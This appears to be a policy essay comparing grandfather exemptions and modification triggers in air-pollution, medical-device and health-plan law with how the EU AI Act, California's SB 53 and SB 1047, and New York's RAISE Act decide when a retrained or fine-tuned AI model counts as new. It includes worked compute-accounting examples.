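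The environmental groups that challenged the rule argued that owners have complete discretion over where a project begins and ends (Environmental Defense Fund's *Petitioners’ Proof Reply Brief* (2026)). They wanted the "substantially related" test to be binding. EPA's *Proof Brief for U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) agreed that the test was not binding but argued that the court could not review it because the agency had adopted it in an earlier action that nobody had challenged.

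The court ruled for the EPA on 28 July 2026. The groups had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole, so they could not win just by showing that some uses of the rule might be unlawful. The court reasoned that a project whose decreases cancel out its increases does not raise the plant's emissions, so it is not a modification.

The court also did not accept that owners could bundle whatever they liked. Owners must still follow the statute's definition of a modification and the EPA's definition of a project, and the government can take enforcement action against an owner who stretches either one. The court added that the "substantially related" test was "far from toothless", because the EPA might be acting arbitrarily if it ignored its own interpretation.

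In 2025 the EPA withdrew a proposal to make the test binding, partly because it had not seen improper grouping in past permit decisions. The court deferred to that judgement. The lack of observed cases is rather weak evidence, though, because a company that avoids review may leave little to examine. The EPA's main record-keeping duty for projects below the threshold applies only if the expected increase is at least half the threshold, so at least 20 tons for sulfur dioxide. The court acknowledged that some projects would escape New Source Review's record-keeping altogether, but held that the rules did not have to ensure perfect compliance.

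### Decreases that come late

At step two, a decrease counts only if it is enforceable in practice and happens between five years before construction starts and the time emissions go up. The accounting rule sets neither condition at step one, so an owner can subtract a decrease that is still years away.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has been building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a New Source Review permit. It relies on the emissions reductions that will come from retiring coal units there. Until those units retire, they can run alongside the new turbines.

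Suppose a new turbine at another plant emits 200 tons a year from the start of 2027, and an old unit that emits 190 tons a year closes at the start of 2031. Counted together, the two changes add 10 tons a year, so the project needs no permit. But before the old unit closes, the turbine puts an extra 800 tons of pollution into the air that people nearby breathe. If the owner postpones the closure, that total keeps growing.

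The D.C. Circuit's older decisions require decreases to be "substantially contemporaneous" with increases, but give the EPA some discretion over what that means. The court therefore refused to strike down the rule merely because it allows a delay. It recognised that the EPA had set no time limit and that particular projects might fail the older test. The challengers had identified seven projects with late decreases but had not challenged any of them individually, so the court did not decide whether those projects met the test. Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s NSR “Project Emissions Accounting” Rule* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to keep checking whether their decreases meet the requirements on timing and enforceability.

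Netting makes sense for air pollution because one ton of sulfur dioxide from a plant does about as much harm as another. It would make much less sense for AI models. If further training makes a model better at designing pathogens but worse at hacking, the reduced hacking ability does not protect people from the pathogens.

### Drift in medical devices

The FDA compares a changed device with the version it most recently cleared, so each clearance sets a new baseline. To gain clearance for a new device, a maker cites an older one, called its predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device.

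These chains can grow long, and the last device can differ greatly from the first even though each step may look small. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the DePuy ASR XL artificial hip back through 95 devices, some of them older than the 1976 law. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after many patients needed further surgery.

Makers of devices with premarket approval can change them through shorter applications called supplements. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted these for pacemakers and other cardiac implants in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*. Between 1979 and 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37 percent of the supplements altered the device's design or materials,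 at least slightly. In a group of supplements from 2010 to 2012 that sought approval for more significant changes, only 23 percent included new data from patients.

Most supplements did not change the design, so the total overstates how much the devices changed. The FDA also reviewed the supplements, and the study did not test whether later versions were less safe. The study does show that a regulator can approve every change while seldom requiring new clinical evidence about the resulting device.

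### Health plans and a fixed date

American health insurance law measures changes against a fixed baseline. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 exempted health plans that existed on 23 March 2010 from some of its requirements, such as covering preventive care at no charge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an employer's plan loses this exemption if its terms become sufficiently worse for members than they were on that date. A plan also loses it by dropping nearly all benefits for a condition. *Keeping the Health Plan You Have*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives diabetes as an example.

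The limits differ by type of charge. A member who pays 20 percent of the cost of surgery pays more as surgery gets more expensive, so any increase in the percentage ends the exemption. Fixed charges do not rise with costs, so the 2020 regulation lets a copayment, a set fee for each visit, rise by medical inflation since March 2010 plus 15 percentage points, or by $5 adjusted for inflation, whichever is greater.

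One of the regulation's examples concerns a plan that charged $30 to see a specialist in 2010 and later raised the fee twice.

| | First rise, to $40 | Second rise, to $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase since March 2010 | 33.3% | 50% |
| Largest increase allowed | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Exemption | Survives | Ends |

With a moving baseline, the second rise would be only 12.5 percent, from $40 to $45, and the plan would stay exempt. The regulation also prevents employers from getting around the fixed date by switching plans. If an employer moves its staff into a different exempt plan with much worse terms, and has no genuine employment reason for the move, the new plan loses its exemption too, and no plan can regain an exemption it has lost.

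The share of covered workers in exempt plans fell from 56 percent in 2011 to 25 percent in 2015, according to surveys cited in *Grandfathered Health Plans* by KFF, a health policy research organisation, and to 13 percent in KFF's *2019 Employer Health Benefits Survey*. The fixed baseline probably contributed, since employers facing higher costs would eventually use up the allowance. But the surveys don't separate those employers from others who replaced their plans for unrelated reasons, and KFF warns that some small firms seemed confused about whether their plans were exempt.

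Employers could no longer gain by splitting increases, so they argued about the allowance instead. Several commenters told the government to use the growth of insurance premiums rather than its medical price index. The Federal Register's *Grandfathered Group Health Plans and Grandfathered Group Health Insurance Coverage* (2020) announced looser limits on fixed charges from June 2021. The responsible departments wanted to help the remaining plans cope with rising costs and keep their grandfathered status.

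A fixed baseline also depends on good records. An exempt health plan must keep documents showing its terms in March 2010 for as long as it claims the exemption. An AI developer could keep a more complete record by storing an exact copy of the model's weights from the cut-off date. A regulator could then run the old and current versions through the same tests, including tests developed after the exemption began.

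## How exemptions change what owners do

Exempting old things while tightening the rules for new ones changes what people buy, repair and scrap. Economists have studied this effect since the early 1980s, first in cars and then mostly in coal-fired power stations.

### Why old machines last longer

The economist Howard Gruenspecht analyzed how emission standards for new cars affect when owners scrap old ones. An owner scraps a car when repairing it would cost more than the repair adds to its value. The standards raise the price of new cars, so some buyers turn to used cars instead. This makes used cars more valuable, so owners repair some cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Since old cars pollute more, total emissions can rise even though every new car is cleaner.

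Gruenspecht applied this in 1982 to the stricter American standards for 1981 cars. According to Stavins's survey of the research, Gruenspecht estimated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher than they would have been under the earlier standards and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, however, carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent below the level under the earlier standards and hydrocarbons 15 percent below. He also found that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would have worked better than the standards.

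Stavins describes a similar model for industrial machines. A firm buys a new machine only if:

discounted total of (yearly net revenue − yearly maintenance) ≥ purchase price

A firm retires a machine when its maintenance costs, which rise with age, equal the revenue it brings in. A standard that covers only new machines raises their purchase price, so firms buy fewer of them until the revenue from each machine has risen enough to justify the higher price. The extra revenue also covers more maintenance on old machines, so firms keep them longer.

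The effect should be worst for things that wear out and become obsolete slowly, such as power stations and buildings. For these, a "short-term" increase in pollution can last for decades.

### One owner's choice

A hypothetical owner of an old plant is planning for the next ten years. A new law requires pollution controls, which would cost $20 million on a new plant and $25 million on the old one. The owner has four options. For simplicity, their costs ignore interest and the plant's value after ten years.

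| Option | Cost of the work | Ten years' running costs | Total without controls | Total with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant alone | $0 | $100m | $100m | $125m |
| Small upgrade | $8m | $88m | $96m | $121m |
| Full upgrade | $20m | $70m | $90m | $115m |
| Replace the plant | $50m | $35m | $85m | $105m |

The old plant emits 1,000 tons of pollution a year. The small upgrade would cut that to 930 tons, and the full one to 800. A new plant emits 300 tons without controls and 50 with them. If the law exempts the old plant until its owner spends a certain amount on it, the cheapest option depends on that amount.

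| Law | Cheapest option | Cost to owner | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls required | Replace | $85m | 300 tons |
| Exemption ends at $25m of work | Full upgrade | $90m | 800 tons |
| Exemption ends at $10m of work | Small upgrade | $96m | 930 tons |
| Exemption ends at $5m of work | Leave alone | $100m | 1,000 tons |
| No exemption | Replace | $105m | 50 tons |

Before the law, the owner would have replaced the plant. With the exemption, lowering the threshold for a substantial modification makes pollution worse, because it rules out upgrades without making replacement cheaper.

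The result changes as the plant wears out. Suppose the old plant's running costs rise by $1 million a year, with or without an upgrade. Leaving it alone then costs $110 million, so an owner facing the $5 million trigger replaces it for $105 million. An owner facing the $25 million trigger can still do the full upgrade, at a total cost of $100 million, and keep the exemption. A low trigger therefore discourages useful upgrades at first but leads owners to replace the plant sooner.

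### Coal boilers that stayed open

More than 40 percent of the coal boilers in use in 1977, when New Source Review began, were still running in 2018, according to a draft of *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

That figure alone doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, since boilers may last longer than Congress thought. The researchers therefore compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review, allowing for age, size, location and other sulfur rules. Differences in the rules helped them separate the effect of exemption from that of age. For example, the sulfur limits for new commercial and industrial boilers above 29 megawatts came later than those for large power station boilers.

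In the published version, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) estimate that exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which is consistent with a fall from 4 percent to 1.6 percent. Half of a group of boilers would retire in about 17 years at a constant annual rate of 4 percent, compared with about 43 years at 1.6 percent.

Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. Equipment that removes sulfur from exhaust gas is expensive to operate, so a utility with both kinds of boiler saves money by running the exempt one more. The researchers put the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, an estimate they call rough but conservative. Revesz, a co-author, has long criticised these exemptions.

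Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, studied the older programme of emission standards for new plants. He modelled how owners decide whether to scrap a boiler, what to replace it with and how to control its pollution, then fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87 percent of them were exempt. In his simulation, ending the exemption in 1985 led owners to scrap 350 more boilers in the first year and cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 60 percent by 1995.

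He also simulated making the standards 10 percent stricter while keeping the exemption. Owners scrapped fewer old boilers, as Gruenspecht's theory predicts, but emissions still fell by about 10 percent over ten years. Most of the owners who kept their old boilers because of the stricter standards would otherwise have built new coal boilers, which are also fairly dirty.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue estimated in 1993 that regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests that new coal plants may not have been much cleaner than old ones at the time, because improvements in fuel efficiency had stalled. Levinson found in 1999 that exemptions had no significant effect on the age of printing and paint factories.

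Some of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues compare the exemption with a law that applies to every boiler, and on that comparison the exemption clearly did harm. Gruenspecht compared stricter standards for new cars with the looser ones they replaced, with old cars exempt in both cases. Stricter standards can look good on this second comparison, as they do in Heutel's simulations, even if the exemption looks bad on the first. None of these estimates can show whether Congress could have passed a law without the exemption.

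### Changes that owners avoided

New Source Review also discourages owners from modifying plants they keep. Stavins points out that this can prevent improvements that would reduce pollution. If an upgrade lets a plant produce more electricity from each ton of coal, its owner will probably run it more. The plant's emissions may then rise enough to require a permit, even if regional emissions fall because dirtier plants run less.

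*The Unintended Disincentive In The Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) looked for this effect outside the power sector, using more than 2,500 decisions about modifying factories and 2,200 about closing them. It found evidence that New Source Review slowed modifications but did little to speed up the closure of dirty plants. This corresponds to the hypothetical factory owner who leaves the plant alone.

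The best test for power stations came from a change in enforcement. Before 1998 utilities had little reason to fear a lawsuit, and the one prominent case, WEPCO, had been decided largely in their favour. The EPA then signalled a tougher approach, and in 1999 and 2000 it took action over 46 plants. The statute hadn't changed, so any difference in the utilities' behaviour probably came from the threat of enforcement.

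Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on their other inputs or on emissions.

Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, reached a different result on emissions. They first estimated how likely each of 249 coal plants was to be sued, based on its past investment, changes in emissions, age and size. Then they followed monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the older, dirtier plants that were the first to join a federal sulfur trading scheme. In the months before the lawsuits, a plant whose chance of being sued was 28 percentage points higher cut its emissions by about 10 percent more. After the EPA announced a lawsuit against a plant, that plant's emissions were about 18 percent lower than before the threat.

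As a check, Keohane and colleagues ran the same calculation as if the threat of lawsuits had come in 1997 or at the start of 1998, and found no effect. They also found that utilities had switched to lower-sulfur coal. This was a sensible way to avoid a lawsuit, because plants whose emissions rose just before the EPA acted were more likely to be sued.

The two results on emissions may be compatible. Keohane and colleagues looked only at the plants most likely to be sued, and even among these the typical risk was 7 percent, so most made small cuts. Bushnell and Wolfram counted a plant as vulnerable if it lacked sulfur-removal equipment, a group that includes many plants the EPA was unlikely to pursue. Small cuts at most of these plants would be hard to detect.

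The evidence that modification triggers discourage investment is fairly good. There is much less evidence that the lost investment made plants dirtier.

### Ending the exemption on a fixed date

Legislators can avoid penalising upgrades by ending an exemption on a fixed date. The hypothetical owner could then do the full upgrade without losing the exemption early, but would have to install controls or replace the plant on that date. If the date were close, replacing the plant immediately would be cheaper.

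Nash and Revesz's objection to exemptions without significant limits supports this approach. The fairness argument for an exemption concerns money an owner spent under the old law. Once the plant has earned that money back, the exemption mostly gives its owner an advantage over newer competitors. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption of coal plants for hampering the EPA for more than four decades.

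Law professors Christopher Serkin and Michael Vandenbergh go further in *Prospective Grandfathering* (2018), an article about the shift away from fossil fuels. They argue that governments should announce an exemption's end date before companies invest. A company that builds a gas plant knowing that it must meet stricter rules in 20 years can't later claim that it relied on a longer exemption. It can also design the plant to pay for itself within those 20 years, or build something else.

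Setting an end date for an exemption may discourage investment that society needs. Lenders may refuse to finance a plant with a 40-year life if its exemption ends after 20 years, or they may charge more. This is a serious drawback when the country is short of electricity. But a permanent exemption doesn't give investors certainty either, because legislators can pass other rules that also cover old plants. Congress did this in 1990, when it created the sulfur trading scheme for old and new power plants.

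A more practical objection is that governments postpone deadlines. Congress waived the alerting requirement for the last 737 MAX models as the deadline approached. Owners who expect a postponement will treat the exemption as permanent, and if one comes, those who prepared for the deadline will have wasted their money. Announcing the deadline early doesn't prevent this and may give owners more time to lobby.

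### Retraining an exempt base model

None of these studies covers AI models, so applying their results to AI requires inference. The findings about delayed retirement depend heavily on physical capital that stays useful for decades. Cars last much less time than power stations, and in Gruenspecht's estimates for cars, the extra pollution was gone within about six years. Developers usually replace a leading AI model within months, because they or their competitors have built a better one, so exempting a finished model would probably do little to keep it in use.

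Base weights are different because they never wear out and developers can retrain them repeatedly. Suppose a developer could reach the same capability by pre-training a new base model for $300 million or by further training an old one for $320 million. Without regulation, it would choose the new model. If full regulation added $40 million to the cost of a new model and the old one stayed exempt through any amount of retraining, the developer would retrain the old model and save $20 million. The retrained model would be as capable as a new one but subject to fewer duties.

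The harm from delaying replacement might not carry over to AI models. Keeping old coal boilers in service increased pollution because new ones had to be cleaner. A new AI model may have better safeguards than an old one, but it is also usually more capable and so potentially more dangerous. If an exemption leads a developer to keep using an old model unchanged, the public might be safer. That benefit disappears if the developer retrains the old model until it is as capable as a new one.

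If full regulation added costs to each use of a model, such as monitoring for misuse, developers would probably also use exempt models more, as utilities did with exempt boilers. They would have a strong reason to keep changes below the threshold that ends the exemption. A two-month review is a minor delay for a power station that will run for 40 years, but it would take up a third of the commercial life of a model sold for six months.

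A fixed end date looks more attractive for AI than for power stations, because AI developers already have less time to recover their investment. A two-year exemption would cover the useful life of most existing models but would still end for base models that developers kept retraining. The European Union's AI Act sets a date in 2027 for older general-purpose models. An end date also reduces the reward for rushing to pre-train a base model just before a law takes effect, since the exemption would soon run out. An end date would do little about published weights, because developers cannot recall them.

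## How AI law already defines a modified model

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product built around one or more models, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Much like device law, the Act judges changes to high-risk systems by how they affect the system's compliance and purpose. For general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, the European Commission looks mainly at who made the change and how much compute they used. American state laws also use compute as a measure, but California's leaves developers to decide when a version is "substantially modified".

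### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety assessment. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. This assessment checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

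Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider.

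The idea comes from the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product safety law, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series this paper belongs to, but Daniel Schnurr, who wrote the paper, takes sole responsibility for it.

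Under the Blue Guide, a change makes a product new only if it also creates a different kind of hazard or increases the risk. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, so it appears to cover more changes. The Blue Guide also lets a company reuse old tests for anything the change does not affect. If regulators allow this for AI, a new assessment may cost much less than the first.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale are not substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This is much like the FDA's predetermined change plans. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose to describe future changes broadly, which gives them more to prove at the start but means fewer reassessments later.

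### High-risk systems already on sale

The Act also has a grandfather clause for high-risk systems. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to a system that predates the cut-off only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 according to the National Law Review, changed it to the day the high-risk rules start to apply (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*). That day is now 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law (William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026)).

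The Omnibus therefore both delayed the rules and widened the exemption. Under the original text, a recruitment system first sold in early 2027 would not have been exempt. Now it can stay exempt indefinitely, as long as its design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have an end date, 2 August 2030.

Recital 177 in the Act's preamble equates a significant change in substance with a substantial modification and mentions changes in "design or intended purpose". Article 111(2) mentions only design. If an employer starts using an exempt recruitment system to choose staff for promotion without redesigning it, the exemption ends under the recital's wording but perhaps not under the article's.

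The definition is also awkward to apply to older systems because it measures changes against the first conformity assessment, which a system sold before the rules applied may never have had. Regulators would then have to work out from other records what the system was like, and its provider would have no approved list of planned changes to rely on. Makers of medical devices from before 1976 have a similar problem with change plans.

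### Hard cases

CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

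- The retailer uses the system for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications, which slightly alters results for different demographic groups.
- It uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring and lower the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

The third change requires no training, but it could alter who gets an interview. The fourth may be the largest technical change, but the vendor might present it as a routine upgrade.

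Changing one system can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk ratings. If the first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the monitoring system. The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar problem when new software relied on an old sensor.

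A change of purpose can matter without any technical change. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot system to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The law is much less clear when human resources staff gradually start using an office chatbot to compare candidates. No initial assessment fixed the chatbot's purpose, so there is no baseline for measuring the change. An AI agent that can plan and use tools might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

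CERRE recommends listing which changes count as substantial and which do not, as European regulators do for medical devices. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, which would suit the companies that contributed to the series. But it also suggests that regulators consider periodically reviewing whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would address the aggregation problem, although CERRE warns that the reviews would add to compliance costs.

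The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The draft guidelines the Commission published in May cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on compliance is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

### One third of the original compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate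 the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is an effect trigger, but the Commission uses an input trigger as its indicator:

compute used for the modification ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

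The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would have been easier to reach when modifying a large model than a small one. In its guidelines, the Commission assumes that a modification using more compute changes the model more. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If an outsider cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

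These substitutes are usually stricter than the ratio. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an outsider uses 5 × 10²⁴ to modify it. That is 17 percent of the original compute, too little to make the outsider a provider under the ratio. But if the outsider cannot find or estimate the original figure, the same modification exceeds the substitute and makes them a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret could therefore leave its customers with duties they would otherwise avoid.

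In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects outsiders who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional cases. For most models, a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

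### The same retraining by two companies

The one-third criterion does not apply to the company that made the model. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model. The law firm Orrick also reads the compute threshold as applying only to outsiders (*EU Commission*, 2025).

Under the life-cycle rule, the maker must still keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, so the Commission has less need to decide when an update creates a new model. The maker must also count later training toward the model's cumulative compute. If it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵ and the maker must notify the Commission within two weeks.

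The Commission first proposed fixed compute thresholds for both makers and outsiders. Its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope*, put them at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the general duties and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. A maker that retrained its model with more compute than the lower threshold would have had a "distinct model", which needed its own documentation and, above the higher threshold, its own risk assessment.

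Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and someone retrains it with another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40 percent of the original compute. The table compares this with the smaller modification from the earlier example.

| Retraining | Who does it | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (40%) | Maker | Distinct model | Same model |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (40%) | Outsider | Outsider becomes a provider | Outsider becomes a provider |
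| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (17%) | Maker | Distinct model | Same model |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (17%) | Outsider | Outsider becomes a provider | Outsider does not, if it knows the original compute |

Under the final guidelines, two companies could produce identical weights in the first two rows, but only one company's change would matter legally. This makes some sense because the maker already has duties for the model, while the outsider may have none until the Commission treats it as a provider.

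The 40 percent result is also uncertain, because the guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by 30 percent. An outsider who reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used only 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is 28 percent of the original model's compute and below the one-third threshold.

Many customers fine-tune a model on its maker's servers without receiving the weights, which can make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides these cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the maker counts as the modifier, the one-third criterion does not apply.

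The Commission also dropped a rule about smaller models. Under the April draft, an outsider would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if its training raised a model's total above 10²⁵ FLOP and it knew or should have known the original figure. Under the final guidelines, an outsider that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to somebody else's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model does not become a provider under the one-third criterion, because it has used only 22 percent of the original compute. If the original maker had done the same training, it would have taken on the systemic-risk duties.

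### General-purpose models from before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this extra time to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle", which includes later training by the provider.

Suppose the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model went on sale in June 2025. If its maker retrains it in 2026 with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is still the same model and the maker keeps the 2027 deadline. Under the interpretation in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), an outsider who does the same retraining must comply immediately for the modified model. A competitor that pre-trains a new model of similar ability must also comply immediately.

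The guidelines don't limit how much compute the maker can use to retrain its model. The maker could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the original amount, and apparently keep the later deadline. The Commission might object that such a large run was a new pre-training run, which would start a new life cycle, but the guidelines give no figure separating further training from new pre-training.

This gives developers a reason to retrain old models instead of replacing them, but the advantage is limited. The Commission could not fine any provider under these rules until 2 August 2026, so the later deadline mostly protects developers for one extra year. After that, the retrained model has to comply no matter how old its base model is.

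A small part of the exemption survives the deadline. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data if they cannot correct past actions, if some information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

If a licensing law copied the life-cycle rule but not the end date, an old base model would stay exempt no matter how much its maker retrained it.

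### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later added 1.2 × 10²⁵ would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶.

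An outsider who downloaded the first version and added the same training probably would not become a frontier developer under SB 53, which uses that term for someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. California's law therefore seems to leave out nearly all outsiders, while Europe's ratio can cover an outsider who does a modest amount of training on a smaller model.

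SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The statute does not define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

This effectively grandfathers older models from the reporting duty, since a developer needs no report for a model released before 2026 unless it has substantially modified it. The developer sets the criteria for a substantial modification, much as a device maker does, though the public can see a large developer's criteria. Two developers could make the same change and disagree about whether it is substantial, without either clearly breaking the law. Developer-set criteria may be acceptable when the consequence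 is a report, but they would be a weak basis for deciding who needs a licence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. This applied even if its own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's.

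California legislators had tried a more detailed rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and made whoever fine-tuned it the developer. The bill classified unmodified copies, copies with less fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software as "covered model derivatives".

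Under SB 1047, the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives from causing catastrophic harm. The company that trained the model therefore kept some responsibility for small modifications that the European criterion leaves out. Critics objected that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what other people do with them. The objection has force, although a developer can test before release how easily someone could fine-tune the model to do harm.

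The fixed amount in SB 1047 could also give a different result from Europe's ratio. An outsider that spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, when the original training took 2 × 10²⁶, would have become the developer of a new covered model under SB 1047. It would not become a provider under the European criterion, because it used only 20 percent of the original compute.

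## Compute triggers for AI models

Compute is an input trigger, like the cost of renovating a house. FEMA had to decide whether an owner's labour and donated timber count towards the fifty-percent threshold, and a regulator of AI models must similarly decide what compute to count. It must also choose between a fixed limit, a share of the original training compute and a running total. Two published proposals differ by a factor of a hundred in how much compute they permit for a large model.

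### Counting the added operations

For ordinary fine-tuning, the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token works fairly well, as long as the developer counts every pass through the data. Suppose a model uses 32 billion weights on each token, and its developer trains it three times on the same 2 billion tokens. The training then covers 6 billion tokens and takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

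Reinforcement learning compute is harder to count because the model first has to generate its own attempts. Suppose the developer gives the same model 100,000 programming tasks, and the model makes 16 attempts at each, with an average of 250,000 tokens per attempt. Attempts can be this long, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the software company Cursor's account of how it trained its coding model.

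| Part of the work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Generating the attempts, at two operations per weight for each token | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Adjusting the weights, at six operations per weight for each token | 7.7 × 10²² |
| Total | 1.02 × 10²³ |

Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP, this run is lawful only if the regulator excludes the compute used to generate the attempts. The regulator should count that compute, because without the attempts the model would have nothing to learn from. Generation makes up a larger share of the total when the developer discards most of the attempts. If the developer trained on only the best quarter, adjusting the weights would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than generating the attempts.

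Other models may also contribute to a model's training. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version. For one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer must rebuild it. Cursor also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up the environments in which it trains later ones. Counting all this compute would require records for every model involved. But if the regulator counted none of it, a developer could use a powerful model to write excellent training data, then fine-tune an exempt model on that data with very little compute.

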